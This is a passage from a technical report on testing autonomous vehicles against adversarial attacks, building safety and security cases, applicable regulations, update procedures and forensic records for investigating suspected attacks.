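The main limitation is that the result covers only the kinds of attack in the sample, no matter how many runs there are. Jha's 131 random attacks caused no accidents, so the highest plausible accident rate for such attacks was 2.3%. But an attacker doesn't pick attacks at random from the tester's list. RoboTack, which chose its scenario and timing, caused accidents in more than half of its runs.

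When testing against an attacker who adapts, a team should report what the attacker knew, how much time and computing power the search used, and the highest violation rate achieved. That rate is a lower limit on the worst case, because an attacker with more time might do better. The team should also rerun its best attack in fresh scenarios, because if it tried 50 patches in ten runs each, the best result was probably due partly to luck.

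### Simulators, small vehicles and test tracks

Simulation is the only practical way to do thousands of dangerous runs, but its results depend on how well it reproduces cameras, light and brakes. Wang's method reduces this dependence by measuring detection rates on a real road and feeding them into a simulator.

Testing on small vehicles adds real cameras and computers at little risk. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) tested five classes of attack on small research vehicles, with ten trials for each configuration. Each trial had five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of attack. They also ran trials with no attack and with a sham attack that followed the same procedure but changed nothing.

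Projecting false lane lines onto the floor changed the steering considerably without slowing the computer. Delaying or dropping camera frames cut the frame rate by about 75% but barely changed the steering. Losing frames may affect a full-size car's steering more. If the rate falls from 30 frames a second to 7.5, a vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 20 centimetres between frames, but a car at 50 mph travels 3 metres.

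An attack based on projected gradient descent cut the frame rate by 68.5% because the experiment ran the attack's calculations on the vehicle's own computer. An intruder might cause the same slowdown, but a printed patch wouldn't. The team measured steering and computing load but not collisions, so its results are more useful for recognising attacks than for judging how dangerous they are.

Sun's team also used a small car and displayed the patches on a phone. The patches made the car steer left by 20.5 degrees and right by 13.1 degrees on average. The car's only task was to drive straight, so the test confirmed that the patches can steer a real vehicle but did not show whether they can divert it across a city.

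Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, ran three kinds of path-prediction model in an Audi Q8 at real junctions. The models were about equally accurate without an attack, but small changes to their input caused errors of up to about 8 metres in the predicted final position, and the size of the error differed between models. Although the models ran in a full-size car, their predictions never controlled it, so the test was not closed-loop and can't show whether the next prediction would have corrected the error or made it worse.

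Zhou's team did a closed-loop test with a real Lexus running OpenPilot. They built a mock car from plastic pipe, put a picture of a car's rear on it and moved it with two small robots. The Lexus approached with its cruise control set to 28 mph. It followed the mock car at a safe distance when there was no attack, but hit the mock car under attack. The collision warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before impact, which is too late for a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react.

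A test track allows only a few such runs, so it is best used to check the simulator. The team can compare the size of the perception error, the delay before braking and the stopping distance on the track with those in the simulator. If they differ, the simulated violation rate needs correcting before anyone relies on it.

### Signs of a weak evaluation

Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* that researchers have no common way to evaluate attacks. Some count an attack as successful if it causes an object to be misclassified, while others require it to evade a popular defence. Researchers also often test defences less thoroughly than attacks.

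In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red flower and put it on the shirts of simulated pedestrians. A single pedestrian never made the car stop for a nonexistent stop sign. When two pedestrians walked alongside the car, each wearing half of the picture, it stopped in five of ten runs. It also stopped in three of ten runs with the plain flower and one of ten with ordinary shirts. If the hidden pattern made no difference, it would still beat the plain flower by two or more runs about one time in three. The study gives good reason to test moving attackers, but little evidence that the hidden pattern matters.

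**The machine can't do the task even without an attack.** The same team examined 27 driving agents and found only one that reliably stopped at stop signs and drove on when there was none. An agent that ignores all stop signs would also ignore a fake one, so it would appear robust to that attack.

**The attack is badly tuned.** In the small-vehicle study, the gradient attack started from random noise of up to 1 unit per pixel value, then took ten steps of 0.01. Together, the steps could move each value by at most 0.1, so most of the change was noise. A defence that survived this attack might fail against a better-tuned one.

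Jha's team planned 150 to 200 runs for each combination of scenario and attack, and discarded those in which the simulator or the driving software crashed. For one combination, only 101 valid runs remained, at least 49 fewer than planned. If an attack caused the driving software to crash, that run should be included in the results, because the same crash could happen in a moving car.

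## Making the safety case and keeping it valid

Test results support the use of a machine only once someone states what they show and which assumptions they depend on. A *safety case* records both in a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument starts with a claim, such as "this car's emergency braking is acceptably safe on motorways", and divides it into smaller claims until a test report or a calculation can support each one. Assumptions are statements that the case relies on without proving.

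Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, use emergency braking as their main example and write its central claim as:

EB(S) ⊆ S

S is the set of states that engineers have identified as safe, and the formula means that emergency braking from any state in S leaves the car in S. The formula refers to the car's true state, but the braking software has only an estimate of it. The safety case therefore also needs a security claim that the estimate is good enough even when someone is trying to corrupt it.

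### One case, two cases or an assumption

A company can write a joint case for accidents and attacks, so that conflicts between safety and security measures appear in a single document. In *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess (2018) doubt that a joint case is practical, because safety and security engineers would have to work with each other's methods. Another drawback is that everyone who reads the joint case sees the details of possible attacks.

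A safety case can simply assume that security measures work. This keeps the case short and stable, and it suits the supplier of a single part who can't know what network the part will join. But unless someone is responsible for checking the assumption, it stays in the document after it has become false. The assumption can also be true but irrelevant to the attack. For example, it remains true that nobody has tampered with the car when an attacker sticks a patch on a truck to mislead the car's perception system.

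With linked safety and security cases, each team keeps its own methods, and every safety claim that depends on security refers to the security claim that supports it. When a security finding changes, the links show which safety claims need review. Someone has to maintain the links, but for a whole vehicle this is probably the best of the three arrangements.

### From a safety argument to an attack tree

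The fortiss proposal links the two cases through diagrams. *Goal structuring notation* (GSN) represents a safety case as a tree. Claims, called goals, branch into smaller goals, and each branch ends in a "solution", such as a test or a safety mechanism. Other symbols mark context and assumptions.

An *attack-defence tree* starts from the attacker's goal. To steal a server, for example, a thief has to get into the room, by breaking the door or obtaining the keys, and leave unnoticed. Defenders add countermeasures to the branches, such as a security camera. The tree can then show attacks on those countermeasures, such as making the camera record the same picture repeatedly.

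Nigam and colleagues add machine-readable labels to each goal in the safety argument, giving the part concerned, the seriousness of the hazard and a keyword such as "stop" or "trigger", so that software can turn the argument into a first attack tree. In their example, an airbag may fail to inflate in a crash, or it may inflate when there is no crash. To guard against the second hazard, a voter inflates the airbag only if a crash sensor and a gyroscope both indicate a crash.

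The voter appears in only one branch of the safety argument but in both branches of the attack tree. An attacker can inflate the airbag by triggering the voter or prevent it from inflating by disabling the voter. A safety engineer who reads only the safety argument could easily overlook the second attack.

The security team then adds countermeasures, such as a plausibility check on the command to inflate the airbag. The safety team has to show that the check won't block inflation in a real crash, and the two teams keep alternating until the remaining risk is acceptable.

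Software can also look for contradictions. It picks out safety and security requirements that mention the same signal and tests whether they can conflict. In the paper's example, an emergency door has two rules:

fire ⇒ door unlocked

no valid identification ⇒ door locked

If one rule unlocks a door during a fire and another keeps it locked to anyone without identification, the rules conflict when a person without identification is at the door during a fire. Nigam and colleagues resolve this by locking the door only if there is no fire. The repaired rules are consistent, but a false fire alarm now opens the door to a burglar. The logic check can't find this problem because it tests whether the rules are consistent, not whether their inputs are true. It also ignores delays, so it would miss a case where checking a message makes a car brake too late.

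### Numbers for confidence

The white paper also gives each safety case three values that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In one method it describes, they depend on how many possible objections the team has identified and ruled out. With 60 objections, 25 of them ruled out, belief is 0.40, disbelief 0.56 and uncertainty 0.03. These figures match the formulas:

belief = objections ruled out ÷ (objections identified + 2)

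uncertainty = 2 ÷ (objections identified + 2)

Every objection counts equally, which is a serious weakness. If a team rules out 59 of the 60 objections, belief is 0.95, even if the remaining one is that an attacker can switch off the brakes.

A security assessment then changes the values. The team chooses a weight w for the importance of security, divides two of the values by 1 + w and adds the amount removed to the third. The table starts from a belief of 0.70, a disbelief of 0.20 and an uncertainty of 0.10, with w = 2.

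| Security assessment | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Acceptable risk | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Unacceptable risk | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.03 |

The first row makes sense, since a safety case that ignores attackers deserves little confidence. The second row is harder to defend. If the original disbelief came from poor braking in fog, a good security assessment is no reason to reduce it. Nigam and colleagues present this formula as a simple example and say that others are possible. The list of open objections is more useful to a reviewer than the score.

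### An argument for emergency braking under attack

Suppose a car has a camera-based planner and a separate emergency brake that uses only radar. The attacker knows the design and can place objects or printed patterns on the road and on other vehicles, but has no access to the car or its software.

| Part of the case | Statement | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
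| Main claim | On motorways at up to 50 mph, this attacker can't raise the rate of collisions involving emergency braking above the stated limit | Claims 1 to 3 | A higher rate in tests with an attacker who adapts |
| Claim 1 | The car brakes for a vehicle ahead even if the camera misjudges the distance | Closed-loop tests with a real radar, and a check that the two channels share nothing important | A shared clock, power line or object list that disables both |
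| Claim 2 | The car rarely brakes hard without an obstacle | Enough hours of ordinary driving, and failed attempts to create a phantom for the radar | Repeated braking for bridges or drain covers |
| Claim 3 | Nobody has altered the radar brake's software or messages | The linked security case | A stolen signing key or an unexplained change to the software |
| **Assumption most likely to be false** | No object that the attacker can place hides a vehicle from both the camera and the radar | Failed attempts by testers who know both sensors, with real objects at realistic distances | One object that does this repeatedly |

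Researchers have already used two small objects to hide a vehicle from a test car's lidar, camera and radar, which is good reason to doubt the assumption. Their result may not hold for a car with a different radar, but the manufacturer should have to show why its radar would do better.

The simulation in which independent braking prevented every accident from a distance attack can't fill this gap because the assumption was built into it. If testers find such an object, more evidence for claims 2 and 3 won't help. The designer can add another sensor, lower the permitted speed or limit the main claim to attackers who use printed patterns. The last option takes little work, but it leaves the car as vulnerable as before, so the designer has to state the exclusion openly in the safety case.

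### What the rules require

Some of these rules are binding law and others are standards that companies follow by choice or by contract.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Where safety and security meet | Attacks on learned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 edition | Requires a safety case, and communication between safety and security teams | Not mentioned |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 edition | Covers hazards without a fault | Cybersecurity threats are outside its scope |
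| ISO/SAE 21434 | 2021 edition | Requires a cybersecurity case and a rating of safety impact | Not singled out |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | Extends the safety argument to AI components | Its scope lists errors and hardware faults, not attacks |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Requires a safety case for autonomous products | Leaves security mainly to a separate plan |
| UN Regulation 155 | In force | Security approval for vehicles, with risk assessment, tests and monitoring | Not named in its general duties |
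| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | Adopted in June 2026 | A safety case, a safety management system and reports from service | Working groups are still discussing AI |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Protection of safety-critical software and data from accidental or intentional corruption | Not named |
| EU AI Act | Duties for high-risk systems postponed | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Named explicitly |

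Article 15 of the AI Act addresses such attacks most directly. It requires measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, July 2026). The duties don't apply directly to cars, but the European Commission must take them into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

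UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) is more ambiguous. It defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", so a manufacturer might argue that a patch on a truck threatens no component of its own car. But the regulation also defines a threat broadly, as a potential cause of an unwanted incident, and requires manufacturers to consider "any other relevant risk" besides those it lists. A careful manufacturer would therefore consider the patch.

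Regulators have known about attacks on learned models for years. JRC's *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), a brief from the European Commission's research service, shows a sticker that made a recognition system read a stop sign as the end of a speed limit. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) summarises a British proposal to extend the regulation's threat table. The proposal lists false messages, malicious code and denial of service, but no attacks on learned models.

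The new rules for automated driving make the quality of the safety case more important. UNECE's vehicle forum adopted them on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reports than on pass/fail tests. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, but it does not specify how well such a driver would cope with a deliberate attack.

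Authorities have to judge such cases while parts of the framework are unfinished. UNECE plans to adopt its guidance on interpreting the rules in March 2027. In September 2026, the United Kingdom told a UNECE working group that some requirements had no matching provision for assessing them. In October, Japan proposed a review of end-to-end models, partly because their decisions are hard to reproduce and explain after an accident.

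Countries adopt the rules by different routes. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency NHTSA, says that each participating country is expected to start incorporating a global regulation into its own rules, or to notify the forum in writing if it can't. NHTSA is also preparing voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027.

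### Frozen approvals and urgent patches

A safety approval applies to the version that the company tested, which is why safety engineers resist the quick updates that security engineers need. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to deal with threats "within a reasonable timeframe", which it doesn't define. But they must also notify the approval authority of any change that affects a vehicle type's cybersecurity performance or the required documents. The authority can then accept the change under the existing approval or require a further assessment and, where relevant, new tests.

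Retraining is the hardest case, because a small change in the training data can alter a network's outputs on any input. For example, the place-recognition network hardened by adversarial training lost nearly 19 percentage points of accuracy on clean images with large seasonal changes, and a team that relied on its old test results would have missed the drop.

Attackers can also compromise a car through retraining. JRC warns that someone who breaks into the connection between vehicles and the manufacturer could corrupt the data for the next training round. The manufacturer might then install the altered model across the fleet in an ordinary update with a genuine digital signature.

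In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed to a UNECE working group on AI that authorities check how a company manages its data, training, testing and changes, so that they would not have to approve every updated model again. This would speed up patches, and an authority could hardly retest every model itself. But a sound process can still produce a worse network, so it has to include fixed limits that each new version must meet before release.

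Some of the evidence is quick to renew. If 1,000 cars each drive ten hours a day with a new detector running silently beside the old one, in three days they can collect the 30,000 hours needed to check the new detector's false-alarm rate. The team can count false alarms this way, but not the collisions the new version would cause, because that version never controls the car.

### Deciding which tests to repeat

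The procedure below works for patches, retraining and newly published attacks:

1. Write down exactly what changed, including network weights, thresholds and calibration. After a newly published attack, the car is the same, but attackers know more.
2. Follow the links in the safety case from the changed part to every claim and test that relied on it. Include parts that share its inputs, computer or training data. A patch that uses more processor time can delay a monitor that nobody has touched.
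3. Revise the hazard and attack ratings, since a published pattern can move an attack from low to high feasibility.
4. Repeat the tests in the table below.
5. Run the old and new versions in the same scenarios and compare each kind of harm separately. Fewer collisions can hide more lane departures.
6. If a result exceeds a limit in the safety case, hold the release or restrict the machine, for example to a lower speed.
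7. Record which version each result belongs to, update the case and notify the authority where the rules require it.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Results the team can usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| Patch outside perception, such as a new message check | Timing, start-up, lost keys, and closed-loop braking with and without an attack | Detection accuracy, if the network and its inputs are identical |
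| Retrained perception network | Clean accuracy in each kind of weather, a new search for attacks, certificates, false alarms, errors shared with the backup, and closed-loop tests | Tests of the radar brake alone, if it shares nothing with the network |
| New threshold in a monitor | False interventions, and attacks that stay just below the threshold | Accuracy of the unchanged network |
| Newly published attack | The attack adapted to this machine, first in simulation and then on a track if it causes violations | Results without an attack |

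Replaying the old attacks isn't enough after retraining. An adversarial patch designed for the old network may fail against the new one only because the weights are different, and an attacker would design another.

A company may have to release an urgent patch before finishing every test. If criminals are already using a vulnerability to disable brakes, a short closed-loop test and a temporary speed limit are probably safer than weeks of delay. If the vulnerability has been exploited only in a laboratory and the patch changes the braking software, the longer tests should come first. In both cases, the company needs a way to restore the previous version, but an attacker who can trigger the rollback can reintroduce the old vulnerability.

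### Whom to tell about a suspected attack

UNECE's Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to report its monitoring results to the approval authority or its technical service at least once a year, "or more frequently if relevant". The manufacturer must include new attacks and confirm that its existing protections still work. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the manufacturer's security management certificate, and the manufacturer can then lose approval for its vehicles.

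Regulation 185 adds reports on how automated vehicles perform in service. The draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) includes report templates and thresholds for critical occurrences. In the United States, NHTSA collects incident reports on automated driving and on driver assistance that both steers and controls speed. In 2026, it applied to renew this programme for three years in a shorter form. These reports may not cover a suspected attack that causes no incident.

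The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets stricter deadlines for many connected products, including many robots, but not for cars approved under EU vehicle rules. Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in their product.

A company should decide in advance whom to notify on the day it suspects an attack, because a yearly report is far too slow to protect other vehicles. The list would normally include the safety team, the fleet operator, the supplier of the affected part and, if people are in danger, the police.

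### Records that separate an attack from a fault

UNECE requires data that allow analysis of attempted and successful attacks, but Regulation 155's main text doesn't list what the car must store. The new rules for automated driving introduce a data recorder for safety-related events, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article from a vehicle-security company. A recorder designed to explain crashes may not reveal an attack, so the designer has to choose additional data:

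| Record | How it helps |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data from before and after the event | A patch or projected figure may be visible in the images |
| The output of each stage, with timestamps | Shows where the error first appeared |
| Software versions, settings and their hashes | An unexplained change suggests an intruder |
| Rejected messages, logins and remote commands | Shows attempts to enter or control the car |
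| Voltages, temperatures and clock errors | An abnormal value suggests a hardware fault |
| Every command to the brakes and steering, with its source | Shows which part of the car caused the movement |

One high-definition camera at 20 frames per second produces about 124 megabytes per second without compression, or 3.7 gigabytes in 30 seconds. Ordinary compression reduces this greatly, but it can also remove the fine pattern that fooled the network. A car can keep a short uncompressed recording in a loop and save it when something suspicious happens. Saving it only after a crash would miss attacks that didn't cause one, so alarms, sensor disagreements, hard braking and human overrides should also trigger a save. Raw data is even more important for an end-to-end model, which may have no intermediate outputs to record.

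Investigators can often learn more by comparing records from many cars than by studying one car's record. If several cars make the same error at one place, the cause is probably something in the scene, either an attack or an awkward road layout. If one car makes the error in many places, a damaged sensor is more likely. If cars everywhere start making the error at the same time, investigators should look at the latest update and the company's servers.

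A careful attacker can keep each error within the normal range, so any single record looks like noise. Statistics on near misses may then be the first sign of an attack. A European Commission paper for UNECE tested such indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The gap to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and time to collision with an AUC of 0.832. Both indicators need a second source, such as the radar, because a falsified distance would distort them.

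The records also need protection, because an intruder who controls the main computer could delete or rewrite a log stored there. A recorder on the separate computer that runs the safety monitor is harder to reach. It can also regularly send the company a hash of the log, so that investigators can tell if someone changes the log later.
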